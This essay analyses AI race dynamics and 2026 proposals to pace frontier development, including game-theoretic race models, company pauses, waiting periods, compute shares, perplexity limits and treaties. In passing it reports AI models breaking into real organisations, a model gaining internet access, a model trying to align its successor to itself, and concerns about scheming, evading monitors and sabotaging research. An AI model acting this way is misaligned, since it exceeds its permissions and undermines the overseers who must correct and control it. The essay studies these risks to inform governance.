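In Bostrom's formulas, a single decision-maker chooses the launch date. In practice, several companies and at least two governments are choosing at once. A developer may launch sooner than it thinks wise because it expects somebody else to launch first.

Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe from its own system at 20% today and 10% in a year's time. Without competitors, it would probably wait. But a less careful rival will be ready in three months, with a system that the developer thinks carries a 30% risk. If the first launch settles the outcome, waiting the full year means accepting the rival's 30%, so the developer does better to launch just before the rival, at a risk of about 17%. It can reach this conclusion without any greed for profit or power. The rival may also believe that its own system is the safer one and reason the same way.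 If both systems are equally dangerous, the race makes nobody safer and prevents the year's delay that would have halved the risk.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple game. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter.

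A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ measures how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest ability to the highest.

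Suppose two teams are racing with µ and e both at 1, and nobody knows how able either team is. If both start with complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI is sure to work. If one team then lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point, which adds nearly a full point to its chance of winning with an AI that works. The extra danger reduces that chance by only half a point, because it matters only in the half of races the team would have won anyway.

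Both teams therefore have reason to cut safety. They stop at s = 0.5, where an extra percentage point of winning chance adds half a point to a team's expected payoff and the safety cut needed to get it takes away the same amount. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team can raise its payoff by restoring its precautions on its own. With n teams, safety settles at µ/(en), capped at 1.

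If the teams know each other's abilities, the abler team wins, and its safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the teams' enmity. The runner-up therefore stops competing once s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader sets its safety at that level. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.3 takes 30% of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

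The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for a few cases:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More rivals usually make a disaster more likely. When all abilities are known, this is because the leader's average margin, µ/(n + 1), shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. The exception is when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

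Lower enmity always reduces the danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They were surprised to find that information increased the danger. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks than one that doesn't know its position.

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI developers as effectively ignorant of their own ability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can compare benchmark scores as soon as a rival releases a model, although they still have to guess what the rival uses internally. In the paper's model, knowing more about ability makes the race more dangerous. But the model assumes that teams already know exactly how much risk they run when they cut corners, which real developers don't. Evidence that a system is dangerous might slow a race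 even if evidence that a rival is close speeds it up. The paper also acknowledges that secrecy makes agreements harder.

The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so only their direction means much. The game also happens all at once, so no player can stop halfway, learn that the technology is riskier than expected, or use a lead to make the system safer.

### Karnofsky's deployment problem

In the race model, more precautions always make the winner's AI safer, but Holden Karnofsky thinks real developers face danger whether they hurry or wait. He calls the question of what they should do the "deployment problem" and compares it to racing through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the runners. A developer who runs too fast may step on a mine, but if they walk, a reckless runner may step on one first, or they may end up at the mercy of whoever reaches the other side.

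Competition gives a cautious developer some reason to stay among the leading developers. If it can make a powerful system safe, it can use that system to do safety research, find security flaws and detect dangerous projects elsewhere. If safe systems were widespread, a dangerous system of similar ability would also have fewer easy targets. But the developer has to judge whether its own system is safe enough, and Karnofsky warns that developers will easily convince themselves that theirs is safer than everyone else's.

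Competition affects that judgement because making a model safe enough to sell takes less work than making it robustly safe. A company can sell a model that refuses most harmful requests and seldom embarrasses its customers. To rule out a rare failure that could end in catastrophe, it might have to study the model's internal workings, train models to misbehave, or have other systems check everything the model does. Karnofsky expects this to take much more work, and partly different work. Customers may never notice the extra work, but they will notice if the model comes out six months late. Similarly, a company can do business with enough security to keep out ordinary hackers, but protecting a dangerous model may require defences that can withstand a government.

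Karnofsky would still find the situation frightening even if robust safety added only 10% to the cost of a project, because so many developers could try to save that 10%. If each of ten developers independently had a 90% chance of paying for it, the chance that all ten would pay would be only 35%.

### Burning a lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down without immediately losing first place. People who write about AI policy call this burning a lead.

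Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals. If it stops, they catch up in three months. If it halves its pace, they catch up in six, but by then it has made three months' worth of progress. In both cases, the company has delayed its work by three months in total. The total delay a company can take before its rivals catch up equals its lead, at least as long as their speed doesn't depend on its own.

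A three-month pause could still be useful, since Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is ready. But a three-month lead would give a frontrunner time for only a third of the optimal pause in his two-phase model if the initial risk is 20%, and a fifth if it is 50%.

The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open the option of a "plan C". As the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, work on its safety, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies overtake them. Buterin objects that in practice this is the same plan as an openly nationalist race for dominance, because people in both camps believe they are the good side and conclude that they should accelerate.

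A company that plans to wait until the last moment to launch also has to know when that moment is, which is difficult because its rivals' best models may be secret. It will launch too early if it overestimates them and lose the race if it underestimates them. Building a lead can also use up time. If a company gains three months on its rivals by making the whole field go faster, the speedup may take away more time than the lead provides.

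### How large the leads are

Current leads are short. WPXI reports that Amodei thinks leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. The gap at the top may be even smaller. Ten days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was only three points behind on another index.

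The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months. Models with downloadable weights are also close behind the leaders. In December 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models on the market by about three months. Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the leaders may be further ahead than they appear.

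Releasing a model shortens its developer's lead because rivals can copy what the model does without knowing how it was built. In distillation, a rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival gets worked examples from a system it couldn't have built, and avoids much of the trial and error that went into that system. The developer can watch for suspicious accounts, but every paying customer receives some answers that a rival could use for training.

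Keeping a model private prevents this kind of copying but not theft. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, the company's lead may last only weeks, regardless of benchmark scores.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies have paused or slowed work this year, which is the best available test of how much delay competition allows. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before offering it to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In mid-September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access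 to the internet. OpenAI remained competitive after both pauses, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Anthropic's best public model in November.

Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding the model back from February to June. A company that delays a release loses sales and reputation, but its research slows much less if staff can keep using the model.

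On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws.

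Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" for an industry with such short leads. But the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The six-week delay applies to one training run, whereas dangerous capabilities depend on the overall pace of research, most of which continues. Anthropic's staff and their AI agents can still improve training methods, run smaller experiments and get more out of existing models. The large run can use whatever they find before it starts in January. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), getting it 42 days late would set progress back by about two and a half days.

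Lifland thinks the group's model somewhat underestimates the effect. Amodei has also acknowledged that smaller-scale research will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all. The decision can still be worthwhile if it causes only a few days of delay, because better security may protect the next model from theft whenever it arrives. But the example shows that a pause achieves little when it stops a single training run and lets the automation loop continue. Lifland expects more from rules that temporarily keep new models out of AI research, because they affect the loop directly.

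Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see the run begin. The delay is probably real, though, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Investors gave no obvious sign of minding. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless of the essay.

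All of these delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. They show that a leading developer can give up a few weeks without collapsing, but they are far from showing whether a developer would give up its whole lead.

### Stopping alone

Many people in the debate want a company to stop even if its rivals don't. They call this SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes making SURA the main strategy. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

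*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues for staying in the race. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and Decker thinks a company can afford them only if it has a lead and enough market power. He expects that if today's leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and take bigger risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, so he thinks a pause now would achieve little. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect the views in it. His argument depends on the leaders being more careful than their followers, and the evidence for that is mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both had models break into real organisations this year.

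A company could give up less of its lead by making its pause conditional on rivals pausing too. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a leading developer halt its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to follow. If nobody did, it would resume, having lost at most the part of its lead that it used up while waiting. But the company would have to judge whether its rivals had slowed down, and Irving admits that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence. He therefore doesn't think a conditional pause is necessarily easier to obtain than an unconditional one.

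Anthropic has taken a few small steps alone but wants the law to make everyone take the larger ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that the company won't adopt the longest waits Amodei recommends unless its competitors do. Häggström believes a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay even if its competitors don't.

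Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies soon became more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top", and concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, whose progress also speeds up everyone else. There is some evidence for this effect. After Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access much like that of employees, OpenAI made the same promise. But giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than falling months behind, and nobody has yet shown that rivals will copy a long delay.

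### The argument about China

An American AI company's nearest rivals are other American companies. A law that slowed them all would deal with competition among them but not with competition from China.

Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to slow development, but not so much that China overtakes the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore supports restrictions on chip exports and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

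Both governments initially reacted badly to his proposal. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, so their positions may change.

In reply to arguments like Amodei's, Katja Grace argues that winning the race to superintelligence benefits nobody if the winner can't control it. This is a strong objection to treating the race as an ordinary contest for power, but it doesn't always favour letting a rival win. Suppose American leaders consider a superintelligence under Chinese control a quarter as good as one under their own, and think China would have a 60% chance of keeping control. If a superintelligence under their own control is worth 1 to them and an uncontrolled one is worth 0,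 letting China win is worth 0.15. Winning themselves with an 80% risk of losing control is worth 0.2, so they would still prefer to win.

The comparison changes if both countries can slow down. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of control to 90% and leave each country equally likely to finish first. To the same American leaders, this is worth about 0.56. Winning a race with a 50% chance of control is worth only 0.5, and racing doesn't guarantee a win. Even a government that greatly prefers its own victory can therefore gain more from a joint slowdown than from coming first.

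Another reply is that slowing the leader also slows those who copy it. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. If American companies halted, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up, rather than the four to eight months by which they now trail. If American companies used the time to improve their security, they might end up with a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman, because China could no longer steal each new system soon after it was trained.

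The estimate of a year is uncertain, since nobody has seen how fast Chinese companies would advance without American models to learn from. They could quickly distil the models already on the market, but would then have to make further advances themselves. Mowshowitz doubts that they would get very far, and thinks the American lead is large enough for the United States to take precautions. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China, since opposing that too would mean China isn't his main reason for opposing a pause.

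How much this matters depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. An American halt might provide one year, but only by using up the entire US lead. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

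## Rules for slowing down between human level and superintelligence

A government that wants companies to slow down has to specify what they should do less of and be able to check that they comply. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. More detailed proposals have followed. Some restrict how a company may use its newest model, while others limit its computing power, the ability of its models or the danger it creates.

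### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company can sell a new model, but its researchers must use an older one for a while to build the next. This slows the automation loop without stopping research or sales. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that staff can still use the model for security and safety research during the wait, once the company has found it safe for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days whenever a model is much more capable than earlier ones, and to let a regulator extend it. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months.

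Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates its effect using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every generation of models has to wait. But it is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, because research continues with a model that is only slightly worse.

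The length of the wait strongly affects the pace of research. Suppose this pace depends on the best model researchers may use, and doubles with every six months of progress in models. Researchers using a model that is 60 days behind would then work at about 80% of the pace they could reach with the newest one. The table also covers a faster takeoff, in which the pace doubles every two months.

| Wait | Pace of research, if it doubles every six months | Pace of research, if it doubles every two months |
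|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95% | 85% |
| 60 days | 80% | 50% |
| 90 days | 71% | 36% |
| Nine months | 35% | 4% |

These percentages apply when the rule first takes effect. The loss shrinks once progress slows, because older models are then closer to the newest. The more AI speeds up AI research, the more a long wait slows progress, so the AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt there will be a fast takeoff might accept the nine-month rule. The rule would probably also let the public use each model before it worked on AI research, reversing the usual order. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research.

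To enforce a waiting period, somebody has to decide whether a model is doing AI research. Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once when it studied its own monitoring, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Auditors would need other AI systems to sort most of that work. The exemption for safety research makes the sorting harder, since the same experiment can serve both safety research and the research the rule restricts. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety research. Dropping the exemption would make cheating easier to spot, but it would keep the best available model out of safety research. A company could also get around the waiting period by delaying the official end of training and using unfinished versions of the model, unless the rule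 covered those too.

Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the longer waits Amodei proposes are also too short. According to Common Dreams, he said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

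### Shares of computing power

A company that has to use older models for research can still run enormous experiments, so the AI Futures Project also suggests dividing up the company's computing power. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In the group's modelling, this split begins when AI can fully automate coding. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause. The group suggests this as a stopgap, because the government could impose it with almost no preparation and companies would still earn money.

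Auditors inside the company would check where the computing power went, and whistleblowers could report cheating. The auditors would also have to ensure the customers' share didn't help train new models. A company could, for example, pay another firm to generate training data, or train on its customers' conversations, so the rule would forbid both.

Safety research is harder to check because much of it also makes models more capable. The forecasters propose making companies publish its code and results. A company that used the safety share for capability research would then fund that work alone while its competitors benefited. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

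Even 5% of computing power might be more than companies now use for safety. Infobae reports that safety work took 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, but the proposed share is a percentage of all computing power, including what serves customers. If, hypothetically, research and development took half of the total, Anthropic's 6% would be 3% of the total, and a 25% share would require about eight times as much.

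The main weakness of a constant share is that most of the extra time comes too early. Suppose it halves the pace of research throughout the takeoff. In the simple model of the automation loop with r at 1.2, this would lengthen the first doubling of software by six months but the seventh by only three. Two thirds of the time gained over seven doublings would come during the first four, when models are less dangerous and less able to help with safety research.

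Growth in computing power also weakens the limit. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, then in about 26 months 5% of it will equal everything the company has today. Regulators could reduce the capability share as models improved, but they would need a reliable way to measure the models' capabilities.

### Limits on ability

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and raising the limit as safety methods improve. They want the first test to be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, they didn't say what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

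Their proposed measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who explains it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. It gives every possible token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

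L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower L means better predictions. The typical probability of the correct token is e^(−L), so small changes in L can look unimpressive even when they come with large changes in ability.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
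| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki favours log-perplexity as the measure because nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear as it falls. He also thinks AI could produce many better pretraining methods in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment research would keep up. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they had reached a safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He did not propose a figure for the first limit.

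Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published its figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as agents. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

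| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have let through most of the progress of those years. Pachocki concedes this weakness. He also admits that comparing companies is difficult because they use different test data. OpenAI's own figures come from its private code.

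Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their scores worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives probability zero to any token containing Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

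Third, a limit that covered only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan sees a greater danger of misalignment in reinforcement learning, and that faulty training environments helped cause some recent incidents. He would also track the abilities of finished models, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

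Larsen and colleagues think even today's pretrained models might be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They still favour the limit as a first step that companies could extend, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would also restrict the search for better pretraining methods, so that unused improvements don't build up.

An agreement among competitors to slow AI development could break competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law requiring the slowdown would avoid that problem and give authorities the power to punish violations.

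### A ceiling on risk

The time since a model was trained, its share of computing power and its perplexity are indirect measures of danger. Ideally, the AI Futures Project would have the rules limit the danger itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government could then require each company to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month.

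This figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If three companies each run a risk of 1% a month, and the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe within 17 months is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40%

The forecasters think the United States might achieve about this level in their illustrative scenario while staying ahead of China. A ceiling of 0.1% a month would bring the total down to 5%. But the total risk under a monthly ceiling still grows with the length of the takeoff. Three companies that each stayed at 1% a month for five years would together run an 84% risk, so a slower takeoff would need a lower ceiling.

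In the United States, aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. A risk of 1% a month is about 14 in a million per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times as high. An aircraft accident also doesn't endanger all of humanity. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its figure is high, but expects that getting the risk down to even 1% might be extremely difficult during a fast takeoff.

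A risk ceiling would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. It would give a company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a compute rule might let the company continue more slowly. Companies could also move faster when they had strong evidence that doing so was safe.

But assessors can't measure the risk the way an engineer measures how often a part fails. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The average is 3.7%, so the company fails. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the average is 0.55% and the company passes. Whoever chooses the assessors could therefore determine the result, and companies would press for lenient ones. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody yet knows how to judge a model's future dangers reliably. They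 warn that regulators could end up approving dangerous work, Common Dreams reports.

Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises similar doubts about the risk assessments Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one. Mowshowitz adds that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access. Compute shares and waiting periods also depend on auditors seeing what happens inside a company, though they require less judgment from the auditors.

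### Treaties and bans

American rules can slow frontier AI development only while the United States is ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. On that estimate, restricting computing power or automated research would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect.

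Gaining more time than that would probably require an agreement with China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes such an agreement being made before serious domestic regulation. The project's forecasters think agreements like this could provide years or even decades of extra time. In the scenario, companies publish all their AI research, which makes cheating easier to detect, and engineers alter data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones.

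The agreement would also create an overhang of chips, which could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. To deter a collapse, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both countries would lose their computing power. The plan also has to deal with chips hidden from inspectors, and the two governments would have to agree on who the inspectors were. Much of the equipment for checking data centres still needs development.

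The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that take more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Inspectors would track chips, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Lifland calls this agreement "Plan S" and would accept either it or Plan A as the basis for negotiations.

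IT之家 reports that Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, many of them far fewer. A treaty that applied only above 10^26 would have missed most of them. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, at 10^24, but even a low limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in about four years a run of 10^24 calculations could achieve what takes 10^26 today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors would find it much harder to check for such research than to count the chips in a building.

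U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The permanent ban needs a clear line between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is hard to draw because AI's abilities are uneven. An American ban would also leave other countries free to continue.

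### Using human-level AI while its successor waits

Several of these proposals would let people keep using human-level AI, but others could prevent anyone from building it if they took effect too soon.

| Proposal | Use of human-level AI during the delay | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods | Allowed, except for building its successor until the wait ends | Anthropic has promised 14 days as an experiment; no federal law requires the longer waits |
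| Compute shares | Encouraged, since most computing power has to serve customers | Proposal |
| Perplexity limit | Allowed if the model stays within the limit | OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures; the industry has no agreed limit |
| Risk ceiling | Allowed only if assessors consider the risk low enough | Proposal |
| Plan A | Existing models could keep running | Scenario, with no agreement between governments |
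| MIRI's draft | Existing safe uses could continue, but a treaty signed now would aim to prevent more capable models | Draft, with no agreement between governments |
| Casar–Sanders bill | A pause now could block human-level AI; later rules would decide whether to allow it | Introduced, not passed |

The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it. Amodei's longer wait also needs a law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will press for a strong one. Common Dreams reports that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since said that states should be free to go further than federal law and promised to make his proposals one of his top priorities.

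### How slowing down could backfire

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing lists several ways a pause could backfire. Research might continue in secret, AI development might come under military control, or a temporary pause might become permanent. Some rules are more vulnerable to these dangers than others.

Secret research is easiest to detect while it still needs a large data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. But a company could secretly break a waiting period without a new building, just by giving its newest model a forbidden task on the chips that already run it. There would also be fewer potential whistleblowers once AI did most of the research.

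Militarisation could also defeat a rule that applied only to private companies. If the armed forces kept their own programme, leading researchers and chips might move there, and outsiders would learn less about what the models could do. Rival governments might respond by speeding up. A treaty that covered state projects would reduce this danger, but governments are especially reluctant to open military laboratories to foreign inspectors. A government could also abuse a risk ceiling by using the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse in this way because the same percentages apply to everyone.

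The rules also differ in how they end. A waiting period ends automatically unless a regulator extends it. A limit tied to a safety milestone could last indefinitely if nobody reached the milestone or if officials kept making it harder. The Casar–Sanders bill would deliberately make its ban permanent, and people would give up whatever benefits a safe superintelligence could bring. But a limit that companies could lift once they were satisfied with their own work would restrain them very little.

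Whether developers can hold back capabilities matters especially if they plan to have AI do the safety research. Carlsmith wanted them to consider holding back before they relied on models that might be scheming. They may not have that choice if companies start looking for auditors, and governments start negotiating, only after such a model appears. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends testing the rules now, starting with a requirement to devote 5–20% of computing power to safety research. It also recommends choosing and vetting auditors before an emergency.
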